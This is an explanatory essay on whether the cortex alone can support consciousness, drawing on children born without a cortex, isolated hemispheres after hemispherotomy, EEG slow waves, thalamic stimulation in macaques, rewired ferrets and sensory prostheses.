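Experimenters can remove an animal's cortex and check afterwards how much was left. Merker reports that rats that have recovered from the operation stand, climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves, and that a casual observer watching them in a cage would see nothing wrong. They can mate, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups. Rats without a cortex do as well as normal rats on some learning tests, but they are worse at skilled movements and complex kinds of learning, and they stop hoarding food. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy move about purposefully, find their way by sight and touch, and can learn to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze from a visual cue.

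One explanation is that a very young brain reorganises itself, so that the subcortex takes over work the cortex would have done. If this fully explained their abilities, animals whose cortex is removed in adulthood should do far worse than those that lose it early. Coppola reports that they do somewhat worse, for example at caring for their young, but that the deficits are surprisingly similar. These animals still show what looks like fear, anger and curiosity, although most accounts say signs of joy disappear.

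Monkeys are closer to humans, but there is much less evidence from them. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl described seven monkeys that survived for more than a day after losing both hemispheres. Only one recovered substantially. One pulled off a cotton bandage and swallowed food. Another moved all around its cage and called much like a healthy monkey, but its face was strikingly blank. Small pieces of cortex sometimes remained. Travis and Woolsey later removed the entire neocortex of two adult macaques in stages. One could stand up and walk, though somewhat cautiously because it was blind.

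Losing the cortex in adulthood may also stop the subcortex from working properly, so the vegetative state that usually follows massive cortical damage may be weaker evidence than it seems that the subcortex can't support consciousness alone. Damage to the visual cortex takes away sight, but further damage to the superior colliculus, a structure on the roof of the midbrain, can restore some of it. The usual interpretation is that the midbrain could already process vision, but the first injury upset the balance of its signals. Losing the whole cortex may disrupt an adult's subcortex in a similar way, whereas the subcortex of a child who never had a cortex may have developed to work alone.

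### Merker's bottleneck

Merker thinks that the midbrain and the structures just above it produce experience in everyone, including people with a healthy cortex. He argues that an animal must decide what to attend to, what to do and which need to satisfy, and that each choice affects the others. A thirsty animal should go to water, for example, unless a predator is standing there. Merker holds that the brain can make these choices most efficiently by combining them in a single model of a body within a world, seen from a single point, and he identifies consciousness with this arrangement.

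His example is breathing, which normally needs no attention. But if someone's airway is blocked, automatic breathing isn't enough. They have to act quickly, and they feel a powerful sense of suffocation. This feeling isn't intellectually sophisticated, so he sees no reason why consciousness should have had to wait for a large cortex to evolve.

The superior colliculus is at the centre of the proposed system. It receives information from the senses and many areas of cortex, lines it up on a common map, and helps to turn the eyes and head towards a target. The cortex analyses many things at once, but the animal can do only one thing next, so the results have to pass through a bottleneck. Merker told Scientific American that "everything that makes our world rich is a gift of the cortex", but he proposes that the results become conscious at the bottleneck. On his account, the cortex works out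 that a shape is a face, but the person sees a face only when that result reaches the midbrain system.

If Merker's theory is right, one conscious content should never replace another without a change in this deep system, even if the eyes stay still. He cites a brain-imaging study of an illusion that combines sight and sound. The colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion than when the same stimuli failed to produce it, and their gaze stayed fixed throughout. This result fits his prediction, but we would also expect it if the cortex produced the experience and then sent a signal down to the colliculus.

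He also draws on Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who operated on people with epilepsy in the mid-twentieth century. They summarised 750 operations in which they removed pieces of cortex from awake, talking patients, and were struck that this never interrupted consciousness. When they stimulated the cortex, they accidentally set off every kind of seizure except one with the complete electrical pattern of an absence seizure, which Jasper could produce in cats by stimulating the thalamus. These findings suggest that something deep in the brain can switch consciousness off, but every patient kept a good deal of cortex, which could have sustained experience.

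### Solms on feeling

Mark Solms bases his argument on feelings rather than the guidance of movement. An animal may be hungry, tired and in danger, but it cannot attend to all these needs at once, and no fixed instinct covers every combination. He argues that feelings evolved to rank needs from moment to moment, so that the most urgent one directs what the animal does. He thinks this happens in the brainstem and does not require the cortex. He told Scientific American that a subcortex alone might support "only the most rudimentary form of consciousness".

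Solms and Merker agree that children with hydranencephaly are probably conscious, but for different reasons. On Merker's account, the children must have a working model of a body in a world. For Solms, it would be enough for them to feel better or worse as their needs change, even if they perceived very little.

In *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp discuss a patient who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain. Some researchers consider this region of cortex essential to feeling and selfhood. When an interviewer asked what he would say if told that his mind was somebody else's, he replied by asking when he had had the brain transplant. He plainly had a sense of self, and he may have been joking. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that this refutes only the theory about the insula, since the rest of the cortex could have taken its place.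 They turn to animals without a neocortex to support the wider claim about the cortex as a whole.

Coppola reaches a similar conclusion from decades of research on brain stimulation and injury. In a review of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, current in the sensory areas readily changed experience, but current in the prefrontal and rear midline areas seldom did. Stimulating deep structures can have far more drastic effects, including severe depression in one patient and extreme pleasure in others. Small injuries to the brainstem can cause coma, but Coppola could find no clear case of coma caused by destruction of the cortex alone. In the cases textbooks cite, poisoning or metabolic failure had probably harmed deeper structures too.

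He tentatively concludes that the subcortex is enough for basic experience when it has a body and an environment, and that more complex experience depends on basic experience. The contrast between small deep injuries and large cortical ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because losing something that merely enables consciousness would also abolish it.

### Could the children be responding unconsciously?

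Matthias Michel replies, partly on the basis of blindsight, that none of this behaviour requires experience. He told Scientific American that unconscious processes drive much of what anyone does, so a child could smile at her mother's voice without feeling anything. Corticalists also argue that when deep stimulation causes emotions, the current may be spreading activity to the cortex, which then produces the feeling.

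Solms answers that the evidence for feeling in these children is the same evidence people have that their dogs and cats feel. Michel can accept that dogs and cats are conscious without accepting that the children are, because he does not rely on behaviour alone. He starts from adult humans, who can report their experience, and extends consciousness to animals whose brains are organised similarly. These animals include other mammals, as well as birds, which have a functional equivalent of the cortex, but they do not include fish or insects.

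This position is consistent, but it assumes that the cortex is the similarity that matters. Michel relies mostly on studies of vision in people whose subcortex was also working, which leaves open what the subcortex contributes. The children's behaviour also differs from blindsight in that some of them start a game themselves and seem to enjoy it, whereas blindsight patients usually have to be coaxed into guessing. It seems more likely than not that at least some of the children feel something, though Michel's explanation remains possible.

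Some critics of Merker doubt only that the children are conscious in a richer sense. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that the midbrain is crucial for consciousness in the sense of being awake, but distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. This distinction is a real challenge to Merker, since animals and people can be awake without obvious signs of experience. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing the children do seems to require reflective consciousness, the ability to think about oneself. Merker never claimed that it did, and a child's pain can be bad even if the child doesn't reflect on it. Merker reports that medical staff are sometimes surprised when parents ask for pain relief for these children during procedures.

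### Testing the subcortex with ultrasound

Until recently, researchers could hardly stimulate the deep parts of a healthy person's brain without surgery. Focused ultrasound makes this possible by sending pressure waves through the skull to converge on a small target, where they alter the activity of neurons. Michel and Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist at MIT who is on the other side of the debate, have written a plan for using it. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical spot size of about 3 millimetres at a commonly used frequency, although in practice the affected region can be much longer.

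When surgeons stimulate the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, patients report fear, joy, sights and smells. Freeman and colleagues suggest suppressing the areas that receive its signals, one at a time, while a person does a task that engages the amygdala. If suppressing a particular area of cortex made a feeling disappear, that would favour the corticalist explanation. Another proposal is to suppress the rear of the cortex in some trials and the thalamus in others, and compare what people perceive.

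Researchers have already begun stimulating the thalamus with ultrasound. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) reports an experiment that targeted several regions of the thalamus in healthy volunteers. According to the summary in *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human*, stimulating the lower front part improved people's detection of visual stimuli when the ultrasound was on for 70 per cent of each train of pulses, but not when it was on for 5 per cent. *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* reports the effect in its title.

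So the thalamus affects perception and alertness, as both sides already believed. Recordings from inside the brain don't settle the disagreement either. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) concludes that some thalamic nuclei seem to act as a gate through which stimuli reach consciousness, but leaves open whether their activity is part of the experience or comes before or after it.

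It would be more informative if stimulating the subcortex brought back lost pain, a result Michel says would impress him. Even then, a corticalist could say that a surviving part of the cortex had taken over. To rule that out, researchers would have to suppress the likely cortical areas at the same time, but Freeman and colleagues warn that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given stimulation setting will excite or suppress neurons.

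### What follows for the sheet of cortex

If these children are conscious, the cortex is not necessary for consciousness. Claim 1 is that it is sufficient, which is a different matter. A house can have two boilers, and the discovery that one heats the house by itself doesn't show that the other can't. Whether the cortical sheet could have experiences depends on which theory explains the children:

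| View | A child with no cortex | A cortex with no subcortex |
|---|---|---|
| The cortex produces experience and the subcortex only enables it (Michel) | No experience | Possible, if something replaces the enabling signals |
| The two produce experience only together (Penfield and Jasper) | No experience | No experience |
| Each can produce some experience separately | Possible | Possible |
| Cortical content becomes conscious in the midbrain (Merker) | Basic experience | No experience |
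| All experience rests on feelings from the brainstem (Solms, Coppola) | Basic feelings | No experience |

Anil Seth leans towards the view that consciousness depends on the cortex, and he thinks that isolated cortex might be conscious. But he told Scientific American that he wouldn't be terribly surprised if the subcortex completely supported some basic forms of consciousness.

If Merker is right, the sheet could recognise every object in its virtual room and steer its virtual body past them without experiencing any of it. Solms's theory raises a further difficulty, because the sheet has no needs to rank. A pump delivers oxygen and glucose whatever the sheet does. An engineer could give the virtual body hunger and fatigue and program an artificial midbrain or brainstem to handle them, but on either theory any experience would then occur in the artificial part. That part is a computer program,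 so even the living sheet would have a mind only if a simulation can do what brain tissue does, and claim 1 would have failed.

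## A cerebral hemisphere cut off inside the skull

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve connections between one cerebral hemisphere and the rest of the brain. They leave the disconnected hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact, and the child relies on the other one. The disconnected hemisphere is the nearest human equivalent of the sheet in the thought experiment, because it is living cortex with no thalamus, no brainstem and almost no possible contact with the senses.

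A hemisphere in this position has lost both its contact with the world and the signals that normally keep the cortex awake. People who have lost only contact with the world give some idea of how much that loss matters.

### Losing contact with the world

Bayne, Seth and Massimini begin *Are There Islands of Awareness?* with familiar cases. During dreams, changes in brain chemistry stop the cortex from processing most sensory signals and inhibit the neurons that drive the muscles, but the dreamer still has experiences. The anaesthetic ketamine can block signals from the outside world and the body thoroughly enough for surgery, but some patients have vivid and occasionally terrifying experiences under it.

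In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the brainstem cuts almost all the brain's motor outputs, usually sparing only those for blinking and moving the eyes up and down. Patients can hold conversations by using these movements, so they are clearly conscious. Some patients lose these movements too, but it seems unlikely that this ends their consciousness.

The most extreme natural case is a severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Paralysis can spread to the face and eyes while most sensation disappears, until the patient appears brain-dead. But brain scans remain normal, and the few electrical recordings show a waking or slightly slowed pattern. Some patients who recover remember being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed.

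These cases make it hard to believe that consciousness depends on a constant exchange of signals with the world. They are weaker evidence about claim 1, because all of these people had a working thalamus and brainstem.

### The argument for islands of awareness

We know about experiences during dreams, ketamine anaesthesia and paralysis mainly because people regain contact with the outside world and describe them. But having an experience doesn't seem to depend on being able to describe it later. Bayne and colleagues therefore ask whether neural tissue that can never regain contact might also be conscious. They call this an island of awareness, and their candidates are isolated hemispheres, whole brains kept alive outside the body, and organoids. They argue only that such islands are possible and worth looking for.

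The stronger form of the embodiment thesis holds that the body is part of the mind, which would rule out islands. Theories that confine consciousness to the brain allow islands but disagree about where to expect them. Under global neuronal workspace theory, an island would need a sudden, widespread burst of activity involving frontal and parietal circuits or something that does the same job. Under integrated information theory, an island could be conscious to a greater or lesser degree.

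The obvious difficulty is telling whether the hemisphere is conscious. Bayne and colleagues favour measures of complexity, especially the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse activates a patch of cortex through the skull, electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads, and a program calculates how much information the pattern contains. The score is high in an awake brain, where areas respond differently and at different times. It is low in dreamless sleep, because the pulse tends to set off a simple, uniform wave. The index also detects consciousness during dreams and ketamine anaesthesia, when people cannot respond but can report their experiences later.

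In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object that complexity may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Experience also seems to require a first-person perspective, and suffering may require a sense that the experience is one's own. They add that a score may not mean the same thing in a different kind of system, just as a temperature of 40°C indicates illness in a resting woman but is about normal for many birds. Slices of cortex in a dish scored 0.2 on an adapted version of the index, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person. Cecconi and colleagues doubt that this tells us anything about the slices, because nobody can calibrate the scale on tissue that never reports or does anything.

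In their reply, *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne and colleagues say that complexity is a marker of consciousness rather than its definition, just as crying is a marker of pain. They agree that complexity scores from slices and people are not directly comparable. But they point out that anyone who thinks animals are conscious already relies on measures first tested on humans.

The comparison with animals shows that we can't reject all extrapolation. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because we can check our conclusions about an animal against its behaviour, which we can't do for an island. The objection is weaker for an isolated hemisphere than for an organoid, since the hemisphere used to be half of a conscious person's brain. Researchers can compare it with its own state before the operation and with the hemisphere next to it. However, they tested these measures on people whose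 cortex was connected to a thalamus, and it is uncertain whether the readings mean the same thing without that connection.

### The operation

In a full hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the fibres that connect one hemisphere to the thalamus, basal ganglia, brainstem and opposite hemisphere. They may also remove some diseased tissue. This is much more drastic than split-brain surgery, which separates the hemispheres from each other but leaves both connected to the thalamus, brainstem and body. In a hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes the hemisphere instead of disconnecting it.

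The isolation is not always complete. Fibres from the olfactory bulb, which carries signals about smell, sometimes reach the disconnected cortex, and Bayne and colleagues mention possible remaining connections through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves. If an isolated hemisphere ever showed clear signs of experience, researchers would have to check these routes before concluding that it could support experience without outside connections.

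The patients themselves are conscious, and many do well. One of the boys in the first imaging study below attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. So if an isolated hemisphere is unconscious, its small size is probably not the only reason.

### Networks that survive the cut

In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two boys who had undergone surgery to disconnect the right hemisphere. One was 17, just over three years after the operation. The other was 4 and had undergone it at age 2. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity.

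Researchers treat two brain areas as part of the same network when their activity rises and falls together at rest. The activity of the two hemispheres normally does this too. The typical correlation between hemispheres was 0.50 in the comparison group for the older boy's age and 0.75 in the group for the younger boy's. The boys' own correlations were 0.09 and 0.03, as expected after such an operation.

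Although average blood flow was only about 37 per cent of normal in the older boy's isolated hemisphere and 76 per cent in the younger boy's, the isolated hemispheres still had the familiar networks for vision, hearing, movement and several more general functions. Activity in the younger boy's isolated cortex also appeared to be synchronized with activity in his cerebellum, even though the surgeons had cut every neural pathway between them. This link disappeared when the researchers subtracted the signal from a large vein, so shared blood vessels can make disconnected tissue look connected. The networks within each hemisphere remained after this correction.

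Blauwblomme and colleagues also tried to estimate how conscious the isolated hemisphere was. They trained a program on scans of 26 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some purposeful behaviour, and 19 in a vegetative state. When applied to the older boy's hemispheres, the program gave a probability of 0.96 that the connected one belonged with the minimally conscious patients and 0.65 that the isolated one did.

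These numbers are weak evidence. The program had only two categories, vegetative and minimally conscious, so it compared half the brain of a fully conscious teenager with the brains of severely injured adults. Taken literally, 0.65 favours the minimally conscious category, although Blauwblomme and colleagues describe the isolated hemisphere as closer to the vegetative one. They treat the result as indicative only.

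In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of a much larger group in Bonn, made up of 26 people who had undergone hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. They concentrated on the default-mode network, a set of areas that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future. This makes it a natural place to look for a mind that has nothing outside it to attend to.

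Injury had destroyed too much of the network in most of the isolated hemispheres, so the researchers could analyse only eight. In those eight, activity in an area towards the back of the network still rose and fell in step with activity at the front, and the strength of this connection did not differ detectably from that in healthy people. Two patients also had scans from before surgery. Each had one network spanning both hemispheres before the operation and two separate networks after it, although in one patient the link to the front of the isolated hemisphere had disappeared by five months.

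In a healthy brain, activity in some other areas falls when activity in the default-mode network rises. In the isolated hemispheres, however, this opposition was significantly weaker. Researchers have seen the same loss in people under anaesthesia and in patients with disorders of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues say that if the isolated hemispheres are conscious at all, they may be less conscious than an ordinary waking brain.

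They regard activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is open to question, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have very vivid experiences. The claim that it isn't sufficient is well supported, since the network can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The scans show that an isolated hemisphere keeps much of its organisation, which makes it a fair stand-in for the sheet of cortex, but they can't show whether the hemisphere is awake.

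### Ten isolated hemispheres and their brain waves

Electrical recordings are better suited to that question, because the rhythms of the cortex change greatly between waking and deep sleep. Hawasli, Chacko and colleagues (2017), in *Electrophysiological sequelae of hemispherotomy*, recorded from the surface of the cortex in five patients before and after surgeons disconnected it. But they recorded during the operation, while the patients were anaesthetised, so nobody can tell how much of any sleep-like activity was due to the anaesthetic.

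Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* by using recordings from awake children. They searched the records of an epilepsy centre in Milan and found ten suitable patients, aged between 2 and 11 at the first recording. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven, and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp, in the year before surgery and another between 7 and 35 months after it. A neurologist removed every stretch of the recordings that contained epileptic activity.

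After surgery, large slow waves appeared over the disconnected cortex. Power below 2 Hz (fewer than two waves a second) rose there in all ten children. It also rose somewhat over the connected hemisphere in nine of them, but that increase was small or variable enough to be due to chance. So in each child, the connected hemisphere looked awake while the disconnected cortex looked more like that of someone in deep sleep.

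To measure this more precisely, Colombo and colleagues used the spectral exponent. Any EEG is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations, and there is usually less power at the faster frequencies. If a graph has the logarithm of frequency along the bottom and the logarithm of power up the side, the points fall roughly on a straight line. The spectral exponent is the slope of that line:

log(power) = constant + exponent × log(frequency)

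Suppose a patch of cortex has 100 units of power at 1 Hz and 1 unit at 10 Hz. The logarithm of frequency rises from 0 to 1 while the logarithm of power falls from 2 to 0, so the exponent is −2. If the same patch has 400 units at 1 Hz and 0.4 units at 10 Hz after surgery, the logarithm of power falls from about 2.6 to −0.4, and the exponent is −3. A more negative exponent means a steeper line, with more of the power in the slow waves.

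If scarring halved the signal at every frequency, the last two figures would become 200 and 0.2, but the exponent would still be −3. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The exponent is therefore more useful than the raw size of the slow waves when the tissue is damaged. The researchers fitted their line to frequencies between 0.5 and 20 Hz, leaving out the peaks that regular rhythms produce. They ignored higher frequencies because muscle activity contaminates the signal there when a child fidgets.

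The exponent of the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children, a change that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). On the connected side it became more negative in five and not in the other five. Colombo and colleagues then compared the children with 44 others who had no neurological problems and had fallen asleep during a daytime recording. Non-REM sleep has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest:

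| Cortex | Closest match, by average exponent |
|---|---|
| Connected hemisphere, before and after surgery | Awake |
| Diseased cortex before surgery | N1 sleep |
| The same cortex after surgery | Between N2 and N3 sleep |

In nine of the ten children, the exponent of the disconnected cortex was outside the range for awake children. In the tenth, it was lower than in all but one of the awake children. All ten had lower exponents than awake children matched by age.

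The connected hemisphere is a useful control because it had also lost its fibres to the other side but stayed awake. This suggests that the slow waves come mainly from the loss of signals from the subcortex rather than from other cortex.

### How likely is experience among slow waves?

During a slow wave, large numbers of cortical neurons fire and then fall silent together. Recordings from inside the brain suggest that these silences interrupt the back-and-forth signalling between areas that many researchers consider necessary for consciousness. The networks can still appear in the fMRI scans because fMRI tracks changes over many seconds, and activity in different areas can rise and fall together on that timescale even if the areas cannot exchange signals in complex ways.

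The best available evidence on how often people have experiences during slow waves comes from sleep, because researchers can wake sleepers and ask. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies in which people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience 22, 28 and 50 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they reported a dream or a vague sense of having had one. In a large recent survey of awakenings from N3 sleep, people reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time. So if an isolated hemisphere were simply in N3 sleep, we couldn't rule out that it sometimes dreams.

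But its activity differs from N3 sleep in some ways. Its waves are smaller than a sleeper's and last longer, and it has no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates. Studies of sleepers have also distinguished two kinds of slow wave. Large, steep ones probably reflect sudden arousal signals from below the cortex and tend to accompany dreams. Small, shallow ones arise within the cortex and predict that the sleeper will report no experience. An isolated hemisphere can't receive those arousal signals, and its waves look more like the shallow kind. So experience is probably less likely there than in an ordinary deep sleeper, although nineteen electrodes are too few to identify the waves with confidence.

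Conscious people can also have slow waves. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have very large ones while awake, and slow waves also appear in some psychedelic states. Massimini, the senior researcher on the Milan study, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness.

The disconnected tissue was also already diseased. Four of the children had malformed cortex and six had suffered brain damage around birth. Before surgery, the affected side had a slightly steeper exponent than the healthy one. That small difference can't explain the large change afterwards, but a healthy hemisphere might have fared better.

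Scalp electrodes also average activity over wide areas, so they can miss a small region behaving differently. During sleepwalking and similar conditions, electrodes inside the brain have picked up patches of waking activity that the scalp recording hardly showed. In one patient with a surgically isolated piece of frontal lobe, electrodes in the tissue instead recorded long silences broken by bursts, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma. The Milan recordings each had only about 4 to 13 usable minutes, so they would almost certainly have missed an isolated hemisphere waking up for an hour each week.

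Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. That seems right, and only a fairly unusual theory would make a full, continuous second mind likely. Something like an occasional faint dream is harder to rule out. The perturbational complexity index might help, and both the Milan and Bonn researchers suggest trying it. However, the magnetic pulse it uses could set off a seizure in tissue already prone to seizures.

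### Why cortex without input falls into slow waves

Researchers saw the same thing in animals long before anyone looked for it in these children. Cutting beneath and around a small area of an animal's cortex leaves a slab with a blood supply but no nerve connections to the rest of the brain. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments in which slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres were mostly silent, with a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of the cortex, produced a steady slow wave about once a second. Slices of cortex in a dish also produce slow waves.

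Cortical neurons excite one another, so a burst starts when enough of them fire by chance to set off the rest. This takes a long time in a small slab and less time in a larger one, which has more neurons and more connections between them. Size alone probably wouldn't keep a piece of cortex awake, because the isolated hemispheres are far larger than any slab and still produce slow waves.

In an intact brain, the arousal systems prevent these silences. Cell groups in the brainstem release chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline, which make cortical neurons more likely to fire and less likely to fall silent after a burst. The thalamus also steadily excites the cortex. Both inputs weaken during non-REM sleep, and slow waves spread across the cortex. Damage to the brainstem's arousal systems produces a similar effect, as does switching off part of the thalamus in experiments.

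Isolated cortex therefore seems to produce slow waves by default, and Massimini calls them its "default state". In the children, the slow waves had lasted for up to three years without stopping on their own. A laboratory should expect the same from a grown sheet of neocortex that received only oxygen and glucose, however well the sheet was wired.

### Could something else keep the cortex awake?

None of this shows that cortex needs a subcortex to be conscious. An isolated hemisphere lacks senses, muscles and arousal signals, and it is the last of these that best explains its slow waves. The other cases help to separate them:

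| Condition | Contact with the world | Arousal signals to the cortex | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid dreaming | Very little | Present, in a different mixture | Yes |
| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Almost none | Present | Yes, at least in some patients |
| Deep non-REM sleep | Very little | Greatly reduced | Often none |
| Isolated hemisphere | None, or possibly smell | None | Probably little or none |
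| Isolated hemisphere with artificial arousal signals | None | Replaced | Unknown |

The first four rows suggest that undriven cortex is usually unconscious. They don't show whether isolated cortex would be unconscious if it were properly driven, because nobody has studied a human hemisphere in that condition. The sheet in the thought experiment would belong in the last row, with artificial senses added.

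Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing signals and perhaps restore "some form of consciousness". There is some evidence that drugs can partly replace the signals. D'Andola and colleagues, whose 2018 experiments produced the score of 0.2 for slices of cortex, found that the slices responded to a pulse in a more complex way when given drugs that reduced the alternation between firing and silence. This doesn't show that the slices were conscious, but the drugs did reproduce part of what the arousal systems do, in tissue with no subcortex.

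A simple artificial signal can rouse an anaesthetised macaque with an intact brain. In 2020, Redinbaugh and colleagues kept two macaques under steady anaesthesia and passed small currents into the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus that Koch describes as enabling factors. At 50 pulses a second, the current could rouse the animals while they were still receiving the anaesthetic. They opened their eyes and moved their faces and limbs, and activity in the cortex became more like that of a waking brain. The effect faded when the current stopped. Bastos and colleagues reported in 2021 that stimulating the central thalamus at 180 pulses a second also roused macaques from propofol anaesthesia and partly reversed the slow waves in their cortex.

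A regular train of pulses carries almost no information. If it can wake the cortex, the thalamus's contribution to arousal may be simple, and an engineer could perhaps imitate it. This favours the view that the arousal systems are an enabling condition. But the current went into a living thalamus, still connected to the cortex and the brainstem, which may have turned the pulses into a much more complex signal, so the result doesn't show that an electrode could replace the thalamus. Eye opening is also a sign of wakefulness rather than proof of experience, since patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no signs of awareness.

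Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) applied current to the middle of the thalamus in people, who can describe what they feel (*Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*). Such reports may show which experiences the thalamus can influence, but corticalists can still reply that the resulting cortical activity produces those experiences.

Subcortical structures may differ in whether they are part of the physical basis of consciousness or only enable it. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's arousal systems and the midline thalamic nuclei might be enabling conditions that only keep cortical neurons excitable. Other parts of the thalamus link distant areas of the cortex, as may the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. These parts might be constituents of that physical basis. If so, a stimulated hemisphere could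 lose its slow waves, look awake on an EEG and still have no experience. A grown or simulated neocortex would then need a substitute for the thalamus that integrated activity across its distant areas as well as keeping its neurons excitable.

The direct test would be to drive an isolated hemisphere artificially and measure the complexity of its responses. This would be hard to justify in a patient, because it could cause seizures and, if it worked, might create a second subject inside the patient's head that could neither report its experiences nor object to them. Bayne and colleagues propose instead studying animals with a disconnected hemisphere, some of them with the visual input to that hemisphere left intact. Researchers could then add artificial arousal signals to some of the animals in each group. If the driven hemispheres gave complex responses even without vision, a lack of arousal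 signals would be the main reason isolated cortex doesn't produce them. If they did so only with vision, the artificial senses in the thought experiment would be helping to make complex responses possible, as well as giving the cortex something to perceive.

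## Living cortex given artificial inputs and outputs

Claim 3, that artificial inputs and outputs can replace senses and muscles, is the easiest of the four to test because many people already use artificial senses or control machines with brain signals. These people are awake and have working arousal systems, so the slow waves that make isolated hemispheres hard to interpret are not a problem.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

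Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT published experiments on ferrets whose eyes sent signals to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. Surgeons operated on newborn animals, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. They cut off the auditory thalamus from its sound signals, and fibres from the retina grew into it instead. The auditory thalamus then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its usual connections.

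The researchers rewired only one hemisphere so they could test whether the animals experienced these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The researchers trained each ferret to go one way when it saw a light and the other way when it heard a sound, showing the lights only to the normal hemisphere. Then they showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired hemisphere could see. A ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone to the sound side, but the ferrets went to the light side.

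They could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, but the vision it provided was less sharp than normal. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that cells in the rewired area responded to lines at particular angles as selectively as cells in V1 do. Cells that preferred the same angle also formed clusters, as they do in V1, but the clusters were larger and less regular, and the "pinwheel" points where clusters for different angles meet were a quarter as common. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) found that each cell responded to a larger patch of the visual field than a V1 cell would.

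These findings fit Mountcastle's proposal, although the rewired area did not work as well as V1. According to Bioprocess Online (2000), Sur told Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

The philosopher Alva Noë took the experiments to show that experience can change while neural activity stays the same. The Bounds of Cognition's *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects that rewiring changed the structure of the auditory cortex. The objection is right, because Sharma and colleagues found that even the long-range connections within the area had become more like those in V1. So the experiments are compatible with the view that experience depends only on what happens inside the brain. The signals from the eye may matter because of how they shape the cortex.

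In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë report a different doubt, raised by the philosopher Ned Block. The ferrets' behaviour shows that auditory cortex took over some visual processing, but it may not show what the ferrets experienced. An animal might have had an odd, partly sound-like experience and still gone to the side for light because the experience was closer to seeing than to hearing.

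### Artificial senses

Humans can describe what an artificial signal feels like. The most successful devices for sending such signals are cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve. A microphone and a small processor drive up to 22 electrodes in the inner ear, and each electrode stimulates nerve fibres that normally carry a particular range of pitch. People who lost their hearing as adults often say that voices sound robotic at first. After some months, many can follow speech in a quiet room and some can use a telephone, though music and noisy places remain difficult.

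Sensory substitution sends information from a missing sense through one that still works. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points that pressed a camera's picture onto a blind person's back. With practice, users could recognise faces and everyday objects. Those who controlled the camera themselves began to perceive objects in front of them rather than vibrations on their skin. This suggests that a virtual room would work better if the sheet's own activity moved the virtual head and changed the picture.

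Electrodes in the cortex bypass the sense organ, the nerve and the thalamic relay. Researchers in Pittsburgh placed 64 electrodes in the touch cortex of a man with a spinal cord injury. Current from the electrodes made him feel pressure and tingling that seemed to come from his own hand. When sensors on a robotic hand controlled the current, he could grasp and move objects in about half the time he had needed with sight alone.

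Electric current in the visual cortex produces phosphenes, which are spots or streaks of light. The Orion implant has 60 electrodes that rest on the surface of the cortex. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, blind users could locate targets the size of a fist and detect a moving bar. When several electrodes are switched on together to draw a letter, the spots tend to merge into a blob. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (2020), Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues instead traced each letter across the cortex with a moving current, and both blind and sighted people perceived the shapes. But tracing takes time, so it works badly for objects that move.

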